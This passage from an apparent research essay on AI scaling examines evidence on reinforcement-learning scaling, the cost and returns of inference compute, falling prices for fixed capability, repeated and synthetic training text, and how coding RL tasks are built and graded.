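The chess study's results may not extrapolate reliably to larger models. When Shen and colleagues left out one of the three smaller sizes and predicted its results from the others, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but for the largest size it was 4.8 points. Chess models also gain more from extra data than language models do, with a data exponent of 0.68 compared with DeepMind's 0.28 for text. RL may well still depend on pretraining at larger scale, but the best shares of 5% to 32% don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic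 should divide their budgets.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings for RL follow power laws as compute grows. This makes it more plausible that developers can plan large RL runs from small ones, but the study does not cover language models.

Evidence from commercial models comes from a more relevant scale but is much less detailed. Meta says that as it trained Muse Spark, a model released in April 2026, single-attempt success and pass@16 both rose steadily with the logarithm of RL steps. The larger chess models' pass@16 stayed flat, so Meta's result suggests that RL need not narrow what a model can do. However, Meta measured this on the training problems, and 16 attempts may be too few to reveal narrowing, since the base model in Yue and colleagues' tests often pulled ahead only with more. Meta also reports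 steady improvement on tasks the model had not seen in training, which is better evidence that the gains continue at scale.

Cursor's experience fits the idea that RL and pretraining work best together. Composer 1.5 kept its predecessor's base model, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining continued pretraining with RL for the next version. Cursor expects further scaling to help, but it also stresses that training must closely match the intended use, so the report offers little support for broad gains outside coding.

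If the chess results carry over, improvements in OpenAI's base models during 2026 would also have made its RL more productive. It would then be hard to divide the credit for recent progress between better base models and RL, because some of the gain would come from their combination. Ord's slope for o1 and o3 would also be an even worse guide to newer models. A developer could test whether better base models make RL more productive by running the same RL tasks and methods on successive base models and publishing the full curves, showing how much each model gains and where it levels off.

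## Can more computing at the time of use carry progress at a bearable cost?

A developer pays once to improve a base model or to run more RL. Inference compute also improves answers, but someone pays for it with every request. Ord estimates that o1 gained about twice as much from a tenfold increase in inference compute as from the same increase in RL. Much of the recent progress may therefore have come with a recurring cost. The size of that cost will depend largely on how fast the price of a given result falls.

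### Ways to spend more on an answer

Longer reasoning is the most familiar method. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each further equal gain in accuracy multiplies the cost.

Ord has estimated how much of a reasoning model's lead comes from this extra length. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, with the previous Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, Sonnet 3.7 scored about 6 percentage points higher at the same length, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. The figures were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 on a practice version of the AIME. Length therefore accounts for between 63% and 92% of the gain, although the model needed RL to learn to use the extra tokens. The estimate covers only one pair of models, and the highest share depends on fitting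 a straight line to scores that can't go above 100%.

A developer can instead run the model many times on the same problem. The attempts run in parallel, so the user waits no longer than for a single attempt, but someone has to choose among the answers. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so at least one is correct about 92% of the time. But on average only two or three of the 50 are correct, and a user who picks one at random still has a 5% chance of being right.

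Taking the most common answer from many attempts works if the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any other. On a yes-or-no question that it gets right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is right 75% of the time and a vote among 101 attempts is right 98% of the time. If the model gets the question right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 25% and 2% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with a small share of the votes if the mistakes are spread across many different answers. But a correct answer that the model gives 5% of the time will usually lose to a mistake that it makes 10% of the time, and adding votes makes that loss more likely.

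A checker can help find a correct answer when most attempts are wrong. The table assumes that the model again succeeds in 5% of attempts, that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and that the user picks an accepted answer at random.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Correct result with 10 attempts | With 50 attempts | With 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
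| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 91% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 80% | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | 33% | 51% | 51% |
| All (no checker) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the checker lets through one wrong answer in 20, the user will get a wrong answer about half the time, however many attempts the developer runs. Attempts and reliable checking each make the other more useful. Outside fields such as programming and formal maths, reliable checking is the scarcer of the two.

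The assumption that attempts are independent matters too. A model with an average success rate of 5% might always solve one problem in 20 and never solve the other 19, in which case 50 attempts would solve no more problems than one attempt. Real models fall between this case and full independence, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested solved many more problems with hundreds of attempts but still left some unsolved.

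In search, a checker judges the model's work before it is finished. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. Only about one complete attempt in 165 succeeds, so finding a proof takes about 1,650 steps on average. If a checker can judge each step as the model writes it, the model can retry just the step that failed, and the proof takes about 17 steps on average. Software can check each step of a formal proof, but nobody can reliably check a business plan paragraph by paragraph, because a mistake may not become apparent until the company fails.

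Epoch AI points out that Ord's estimates mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out methods such as choosing the best of many attempts, so the returns to inference compute may be higher than he says. Given the arithmetic above, those higher returns should apply mainly where checking answers is cheap and reliable.

### How much training it can replace

The first estimates of how much inference compute can replace training compute came before reasoning models. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI reviewed the methods then available and concluded that a developer could often cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Developers could replace more training compute this way on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming.

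In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues used competition maths problems to test whether extra inference compute could substitute for pretraining. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, the small model with extra inference compute could outperform a model about 14 times larger, given the same total compute. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped little, and pretraining a larger model was a better use of the compute. Pretraining also became more worthwhile as the number of questions the model would have to answer increased.

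RL has since taught models to reason for much longer, so these rates are out of date. But the limit on hard problems remains. At a success rate of one in a million, a developer needs almost 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer.

Larger models also take more computing to run, so the gap between the two approaches is smaller than it first appears. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) adopts Villalobos and Atkinson's assumptions that model size grows with the square root of training compute and that the computing needed for each token grows with model size. Increasing pretraining compute 100-fold therefore produces a model that needs ten times as much computing per token. According to the studies Ord cites, getting the same gain from inference takes about 1,000 times as much computing as the original model uses. That is still about 100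 times as much per answer as the larger model would need, though it avoids the larger training run.

Whether extra inference is cheaper than better training depends on how many answers are needed. If better training costs $100 million and the alternative is ten cents of extra inference per answer, inference is cheaper up to a billion answers. A popular chatbot soon passes that number, which makes training the cheaper choice, but extra inference is cheaper for a laboratory that wants one proof.

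### Progress on a fixed budget

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much recent progress remains when spending stays the same. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the prices at the time. They took those prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

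On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer grew about 3.7-fold a year among these models, and about 2-fold with cost held fixed. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the measured progress on this benchmark accompanied higher spending. Under a low price cap, progress on the benchmark had nearly stopped.

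The other two benchmarks look much better. The best scores improved only 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores on SWE-bench Verified, and only 14% faster on the practice AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL helped most with maths and coding, and that it did not directly make inference more expensive.

This can be true even though Ord attributed 92% of Sonnet 3.7's gain on the practice AIME to longer reasoning. Ord compared how many tokens two models used, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the dollar cost of using many models over time. If the price per token falls about as fast as solutions get longer, longer reasoning can produce most of the gain without costing users more.

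These percentages rest on little data. SWE-bench Verified contributes only 21 price observations. Only seven of the models studied set a new record on GPQA Diamond, and controlling for cost doesn't change the trend among them. Their cost rose over time, so seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from the effect of time.

### The falling price of a fixed result

Ord expects the cost of each use to remain a burden. Epoch AI agrees that it can start high but doubts that it will stay high. Developers can distil a strong model into a smaller one, engineers keep finding ways to generate tokens more efficiently, and new chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Models can also learn to reason more briefly, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

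Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. The cost fell less, to about a third, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough overall estimate of five- to tenfold.

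If costs fall tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. If they fall fivefold a year, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000. Epoch AI adds that the fall might slow, because a model may need some minimum size to act as a capable agent and because heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

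A later Epoch AI study found an even faster fall. Roodman and Bye's summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. They speak of five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the measurements start in 2023 and that the earlier figures are extrapolated from that trend and outside research.

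Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the study's most striking case. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a roughly 725-fold fall. That rate, over 80-fold a year, is far from typical of the study's results. The starting point is also doubtful, because Roodman and Bye date o3's release to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI had released only the smaller o3-mini.

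How fast prices fall depends a lot on how new the capability is. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the study's finding that prices fall about 66% a quarter when a score is first the best available and 32% a quarter after two years. Over a year, those rates amount to falls of about 75-fold and fivefold. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell fastest among the strongest models, dropping 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

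One explanation is that a company can charge a premium while it has no competitors. Some of the early fall in price would then come from profit margins, which can shrink only so far. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at open models, which should sell close to cost because anyone can run them. On GPQA Diamond, the total fall of about 5.3-fold a year is the product of roughly 3.2 from better methods, 1.4 from cheaper hardware and 1.15 from competition. On the practice AIME, where prices fell nearly 12-fold, competition accounts for a factor of about 2.5. Better methods contribute about the same factor on both benchmarks, and that improvement would have to continue for prices to keep falling quickly.

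*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall using a different measure, the price per token at a given level of capability. It combines over 21,000 list prices with estimates of each model's capability based on benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell about 40% a year, though other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores give between 29% and 59%. The fall came entirely from better models entering at similar prices. Half of it happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

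| What the price buys | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| A given benchmark score by the cheapest route (Roodman and Bye) | 2023–2026 | 13 |
| A given score on the practice AIME (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 12 |
| A given score on GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 5 |
| The cheapest token from a model above a high capability threshold (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 2.3 |
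| A typical token at a given capability (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 1.7 |

Differences in token use explain part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. If a newer model needs an eighth as many tokens for the same problem, as on FrontierMath, the price of a solution can fall even while the price of a token rises. The rates of decline for a given score also follow the cheapest model on a single test, so a developer can raise them by tuning a small model to that test. A customer with varied work will probably see prices fall more slowly than the 13-fold rate.

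Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which would settle much of the argument. The August 2026 version of the paper reported a result, but the November version withdraws it because the data don't establish a fall. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. One calculation shows prices rising by 0.79 a year in logarithms and another shows them falling by 0.48, and both are consistent with no change. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the larger Epoch AI study, so they aren't evidence against that study's findings either.

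### Why the best results keep getting dearer

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, over the same period that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They explain this with an example in which the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, so the new best result costs ten times as much as the old one.

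Suppose the cost of each level of capability falls to a tenth every year, and each year's best new model costs five times as much per task at launch as the previous year's did.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's level | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| Second model's level | – | $5 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Third model's level | – | – | $25 | $2.50 |

The frontier moves up a level every year, and a customer who always wants the best pays $25 per task by the second year. A customer who never spends more than $1 per task moves up a level about every 1.7 years, so progress on a fixed budget continues at about 60% of the frontier's speed.

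Across the full range of estimates, that share runs from about two-thirds (a threefold rise and a tenfold fall) down to just over a third (an 18-fold rise and a fivefold fall). Gundlach and colleagues' own result on GPQA Diamond gives a share of about half. The burden that Ord describes therefore falls on whoever buys the newest capability. For everyone else it is mostly a delay, which lengthens with every generation as long as frontier costs keep growing.

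Inference costs per task can't keep rising fivefold a year indefinitely. At that rate, $1 becomes over $3,000 in five years, and few tasks are worth that much. Chips are also a limit. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, which leaves little room for more frontier use if each task needs several times as much computing. Expensive inference also raises the cost of each RL attempt, so developers can afford fewer attempts or fewer experiments. Hindustan Times cites an Epoch AI estimate that training costs for frontier models have already risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

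In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI describes the same two trends as a problem for people who test what AI will soon be able to do. An expensive run today can show capabilities that many users will be able to afford in a year or two, but testers need enough money to pay for it. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a version of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

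### Compared with paying a person

The cost per task can rise because models are doing longer tasks. If one model does an hour of human work for $5 and its successor does ten hours of human work for $50, the cost per task has risen tenfold, but the customer still pays $5 for each hour of human work. Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research with the point that even the high initial costs should be compared with what a person would charge. On this view, inference becomes a burden when a model needs more and more computing for work that takes a person the same amount of time.

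Ord has examined hourly costs of this kind for models on METR's tasks, and argues that much of the growth in time horizons came from higher spending, while performance per dollar improved more slowly. Epoch AI objects that he included only models that were the best available at release, so his comparison misses how much cheaper the same work later became. The objection is fair, but later price drops don't help a company that needs the newest capability now.

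Whether o3 costs less than a person can depend on how many tokens it uses, as a rough calculation shows for tasks at its time horizon of about an hour and a half. If each attempt takes a million tokens, which is Ord's guess, at an assumed price of $10 per million, an attempt costs $10 and a success costs $20, since half the attempts fail. A person paid $60 an hour would cost $90. If someone at the same wage also has to spend 15 minutes checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $50. If the model also uses all 16 million tokens that METR allowed, the cost with checking rises to $350, nearly four times the person's pay.

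Checking makes up a larger share of the cost as inference gets cheaper. If the price of tokens in the first case fell another tenfold, each success would still cost $32, of which $30 would be the checker's time. Further price cuts would then save almost nothing unless models became more reliable or their output became easier to check.

Falling prices can still close a large gap in a few years if the model's work is good enough. A model that costs 100 times as much as a person would match the person's price after two years if its price fell tenfold a year, and after just under three years if it fell fivefold a year. But the quality of the work is often the obstacle, rather than the price. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models on its staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two with the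 highest ECI scores.

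## Can synthetic text replace human text?

RL works better on a well-pretrained model, and pretraining needs text. A developer who has run out of new human text can train on the old text again, have a model rewrite it, or have a model write new text with no source document. People call both rewritten and freely generated text "synthetic data", but the two carry different risks because rewritten text is based on a human document, while freely generated text depends on what the model learned in training.

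### Training on the same text again

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on repeated text. They found that, for a fixed amount of compute, up to four epochs (full passes over the dataset) worked almost as well as the same number of tokens of new text. Further repetition helped less and less.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this decline on models with 23 to 361 million parameters. For each model trained on repeated text, they calculated how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If 1 billion tokens read twice match 1.9 billion fresh tokens, the second reading is worth 90% as much as fresh text. They found that a second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to 50% after about five epochs when the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter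 (counting repeats), and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

The loss caused by repetition grew almost in proportion to extra epochs divided by unique tokens per parameter. Doubling the model size therefore does about as much harm as doubling the extra epochs. In separate experiments with a fixed stock of 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

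Their fitted equations also put an upper limit on useful compute. With 1 billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss comes from training a model with 297 million parameters for 5.6 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raises the predicted loss, whether it goes into a larger model or more epochs. A single pass over the same tokens, at the best ratio for fresh text of about 25 tokens per parameter, would train a model with only 40 million parameters. Repetition therefore lets training compute grow about 40-fold after fresh text runs out, which is roughly two and a half years of growth at the rate since 2010. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues already allowed for repetition, so these years can't simply be added to it.

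Better training settings can probably raise the limit. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its data. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 257 million parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Using much stronger weight decay than usual and retuning the other settings cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a model with 30 million parameters needed a weight decay as high as 1.6 when trained for many epochs, 16 times a common setting. Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe, so they may have underestimated the limit.

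*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses repetition and strong regularisation together with larger models and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models. It estimates that the best combination would match the baseline with 5.17 times less data. That figure is the limit the method approaches with unlimited compute, and it comes from experiments with 200 million tokens, 160,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4 used. Still, it shows that some of the apparent text shortage came from training methods that used text poorly.

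### Writing without a source

A developer can ask a model for a million textbook chapters without supplying any text, so free generation has no obvious limit on volume. The best-known danger is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. When each model learns from text the previous model wrote, rare material disappears first.

Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 human documents, and a model learns to include it at exactly that rate. If the model writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it. The fact may instead appear two or three times by luck, but once it disappears it can't come back, so the losses accumulate. The chance that the fact is gone is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Common facts are much safer. Real models may lose rare material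 faster than this because they tend to favour typical wording, and they can also pass on their mistakes.

Text can lose some of its variety in a single round of rephrasing. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a small, ordinary chat model rephrase 500 web documents, then sorted the originals and the rephrased versions into eight groups by meaning. Only 42% of the rephrased versions were in the same group as their originals. They were also more predictable, with fewer of the unusual passages found in human writing.

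In response to the collapse argument, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can largely avoid the problem by adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text. In the example above, the original document then stays in every training set, so the fact can't disappear. This is a good answer to the claim that synthetic data must ruin later models, but it doesn't show that synthetic data can replace new human text, because keeping the old documents preserves only what they contain.

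### Rewriting when human text is plentiful

In rewriting, a model turns each human document into a new version, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured how much of the training data should consist of rewrites. They extended the Hoffmann law to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

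N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the stock of human tokens. The irreducible loss, E, now depends on the rewrite share:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The formula divides the test text into a part that human training text covers better and a part that rewrites cover better. The sizes of these parts are λₙ and λₛ, while ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well the less suitable kind of training text covers each one. Raising R increases the λₙ term, because the model gets less human text, but reduces the λₛ term, so the best share balances these two effects.

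F is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026):

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

The expression (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the human text. With 5 billion human tokens and 40 billion training tokens, half of them rewrites, the model makes four passes, and the penalty applies to three of them. If it makes one pass or less, F is zero.

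Roberts and colleagues also count the compute used for rewriting. If the rewriter has Nᵣ parameters, the total is

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

because reading the source and writing the new version each take about 2Nᵣ FLOP per token. The total leaves out the cost of training the rewriter.

They first assumed that the supply of human text was unlimited. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrote it. Under the law, the best share of rewrites for general text rose from under 10% at a total budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP.

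Much of this rise occurs because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as models get larger. At the smallest budget, the best model has about 300 million parameters, and producing a rewritten token takes about four times as much compute as training on it. For the largest model, with 22 billion parameters, rewriting adds only about 5% to the compute used for each rewritten token.

Roberts and colleagues trained four models at 10²² FLOP, 33 times the largest budget used for the forecast. The models were the same size and trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows their scores in bits per byte, a form of loss where lower is better, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

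| Share of rewrites | General text | Maths | Code | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |

The forecast was right about which of the four shares was best for general text, and its predicted loss was within 1.1% of the measured loss. But rewriting hardly changed accuracy on the questions. The large gains in maths and code were also in predicting reference answers, which is easier than solving the problems.

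The exact share of rewrites matters less than the rise to 32% suggests. With the constants fitted for general text, a 10% share already gives about 92% of the largest possible reduction in irreducible loss. Rewrites therefore seem to supply something the original text lacked, and a modest amount is enough. Part of what they supply is code, since the programming source accounts for a third of the average improvement on general text. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, while SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of it.

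The model trained on 32% rewrites predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources in the general test, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. This shows that a rewriter's ability does not set a strict limit on models trained on its output. It is weaker evidence that the rewrites caused the advantage, because the model trained only on human text already beat the rewriter on six sources. The rewriter was also the chat version of SmolLM2, which predicts ordinary text worse than the base version, and the base version still beats the model trained partly on rewrites on 13 of the 16 sources.

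### Rewriting when human text is scarce

A developer building the world's strongest model has no stronger model to rewrite its training text. Roberts and colleagues simulated this with only 5 billion tokens of human text. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the text. They then taught it to rewrite documents, using 7 million tokens of examples written by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2. The rewriter produced several versions of each document, and no rewritten text was repeated in training.

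They measured each compute budget by the number of passes over the human text that it would pay for, from 3 to 24. The models trained only on human text got worse beyond three passes. At every size, the best mixture of human and rewritten text beat the best result from human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. These are its scores on general text with the largest budget:

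| Training data | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Human text only, at the end of training | 1.512 |
| Rewrites only | 1.264 |
| Human text only, at the best point during training | 1.241 |
| 71% rewrites, 29% human text | about 1.165 |

A developer would stop training before the model got worse, so the fair comparison is between 1.241 and 1.165, an improvement of about 6%. The human-only runs might also have done better with stronger regularisation, since Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on fresh text.

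The improvement had nearly levelled off by then. The best score at a budget of 21 passes was about 1.169, and raising the budget to 24 passes lowered it by only 0.004. With the constants fitted for this model size, the law predicts a best score of about 1.16 at 24 passes, the same at 48, and slightly worse at 100. Unlimited fresh human text would bring it to about 1.08. These extrapolations are rough, because the fit has a typical error of 0.015 and the data barely constrain one of its exponents. They still suggest that rewriting leaves much of the shortage of human text in place.

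The results also vary by subject. On maths and code, mixtures with rewrites beat human text alone at every budget. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions, human text alone was better for the largest model up to a budget of six passes, and for the smallest model at every budget but one.

### Other estimates of the gain

Roberts and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 study by Feiyang Kang and colleagues, who trained over a thousand models on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Among the mixtures with rephrased text, the best were about 30% rephrased, and rephrased text alone did worse than human text. This is close to the 32% that Roberts and colleagues found using FineWeb-Edu, but the agreement is partly a coincidence because the best share depends on the web text used. When they replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a stronger collection of web text, the best share fell to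 about 8%, and the reduction in irreducible loss was only about a fourteenth as large. Developers who already select their text well can therefore expect less benefit from rewriting it.

Adding more synthetic text also brings diminishing returns. In a 2025 study, Zeyu Qin and colleagues used a 123-billion-parameter model to generate maths text from web documents, then continued training smaller models on that text. The benefit levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, about 1% of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining data, and larger models reached that point with fewer tokens.

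It is less clear whether rewriting stops helping as models grow. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* projects that paraphrases will stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters, but they still helped the model with 22 billion. That result counts against the projection, but a single run on FineWeb-Edu is weak evidence about much larger models trained on better text.

The most optimistic results come from SynPro, a rewriting system that Yu and Xiong built. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters about a tenth of the text that the compute-optimal rule recommends. Each model trains on human text and rewritten versions of it until it stops improving. RL then adjusts the rewriters, rewarding text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful for teaching the model what it hasn't yet learned. The rewriters add a new batch to the existing data, and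 training continues. Yu and Xiong ran this process for three rounds.

With a tenth of the recommended text, SynPro gave the benefit of 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as simple repetition did. Because accuracy rises slowly with extra text, the 5.2-fold gain for the 400-million-parameter model amounts to a rise in accuracy of only 3.5 percentage points across nine tests, from 46.8% to 50.3%.

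Keeping earlier rewrites helped, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues' argument would suggest. The full method closed 79% of the accuracy gap between training on repeated text and training on fresh text, compared with 57% when Yu and Xiong discarded each old batch of rewrites.

The largest model scored 58.6% with SynPro, starting from 4 billion human tokens, and 57.8% when trained on 70 billion tokens of fresh human text. Faithful rewrites of 4 billion tokens are unlikely to contain more facts than 70 billion tokens from the same collection, so some of the advantage probably comes from presenting the facts in a form closer to the tests. Yu and Xiong used FLAN, a collection of instruction examples, to help choose useful rewrites, and many of the rewrites were questions with answers. The rewriters may also have added outside knowledge, because they started as a chat model already trained on other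 text. But Yu and Xiong report gains on ordinary held-out text too, so a better match to the tests can't explain all of the improvement.

### Where new information can come from

When a model trained only on a fixed collection of text rewrites that collection, it can't add facts about the world that the text neither states nor implies, but it can make the existing information easier to learn. For example, a page that says a bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 2002 implies that the bridge was open for 70 years. A rewrite can state this directly or present it as a question and answer that shows the subtraction. The model can also add information it learned from another page about the bridge, so that related facts from separate documents appear together. Both methods use compute to make the same text more useful for training.

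The experiments with scarce text support this explanation, because the rewriters had little outside knowledge to contribute. Using a better rewriter made little difference. When Roberts and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model on rewrites from the 3-billion-parameter one, the best mixtures closed at most 22% of the gap between the two models, and in one case the result got slightly worse.

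A small amount of outside data can have a larger effect. Roberts and colleagues also gave the 1-billion-parameter rewriter the full chat training used for SmolLM2, which includes more outside examples. Models trained on its rewrites improved by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average. Programming languages and one mixed source accounted for 80% of that gain, and scores on half of the 16 sources got worse. The gain seems to come more from transferring particular skills than from using the original documents better.

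Checking synthetic text also adds information. A rewriter may introduce errors, and those in the scarce-text experiments made arithmetic mistakes and invented details. Removing the false versions adds knowledge that the rewriter lacked. In SynPro, trained judges do part of this checking. After RL, 96% of the chat model's rewrites in question-and-answer and similar formats were faithful to their sources, compared with 35% before. But a faithfulness check only tests agreement with the source, so it can't detect errors in the source itself. Checking reasoning solutions goes further, because a program can confirm a result that no document contains. For most subjects, new facts still have to come from people, measurements or experiments.

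### A larger stock with the same limit

Rewriting makes the stock of human text last longer but doesn't remove the limit. A fivefold increase, near the top of SynPro's main results, is a generous estimate for text that developers have already filtered well. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, as Villalobos and colleagues forecast, that increase lasts just under two years. At the slower growth from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, about 1.5-fold a year, it lasts four years. The gain may partly overlap with those from repetition and stronger regularisation, since all three methods extract more from the same documents.

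According to the law for plentiful text, a model trained only on human text from FineWeb-Edu would need about five times as many tokens to match the best mixture at 10²² FLOP. An alternative fit gives 12 times as many. Both fits imply that beyond some budget, between about 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no amount of FineWeb-Edu text would be enough. But FineWeb-Edu contains little code, and human-written code might close much of the gap, so the result does not show that synthetic text beats human text in general.

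These experiments were all run far below the scale at which the shortage of human text matters. The scarce-text tests started from 5 billion tokens of human text, less than 1/6,000 of the number DeepSeek-V4 used, and the models that rewrote the text were too weak to infer much that was useful from it. A much stronger model might extract more from each document, but it might also gain less from training on the rewrites, because it would already have learned more from the originals.

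## Can training tasks be built fast enough, and do the skills transfer?

Pretraining uses text that people had already written for other reasons, but for RL, developers have to build most of the tasks or pay someone else to. If good tasks run short, extra RL compute goes into repeating old ones. If training in one field doesn't help in others, developers will need separate tasks for each field.

### Inside a coding task

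In a coding environment, the model gets a code repository and the tools to edit and run it. A task adds a goal and a grader. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a model on 1,000 repository tasks written by experts. Each task uses one version of a real repository and asks for a specific change, and two groups of tests grade the result. "Fail-to-pass" tests, which the model never sees, fail on the original code and pass on the expert's solution, so they check whether the model made the change. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass on both and catch damage to features that already worked.

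The score is the share of fail-to-pass tests that succeed, but it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. A model that passes 3 of 12 fail-to-pass tests scores 0.25. If it passes all 12 but breaks one old feature, it scores zero, so it can't raise its score by breaking old features to add new ones.

In a copy of a spreadsheet program, the model might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use environments, and Epoch AI published the results in early 2026. They say that one copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task because repositories are easy to set up.

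### When every attempt gets the same score

As in the earlier maths example, a task teaches nothing when all attempts pass or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that G attempts all get the same pass-or-fail score is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

| Success rate | Chance of no signal from 8 attempts | From 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | nearly 0% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
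| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% |

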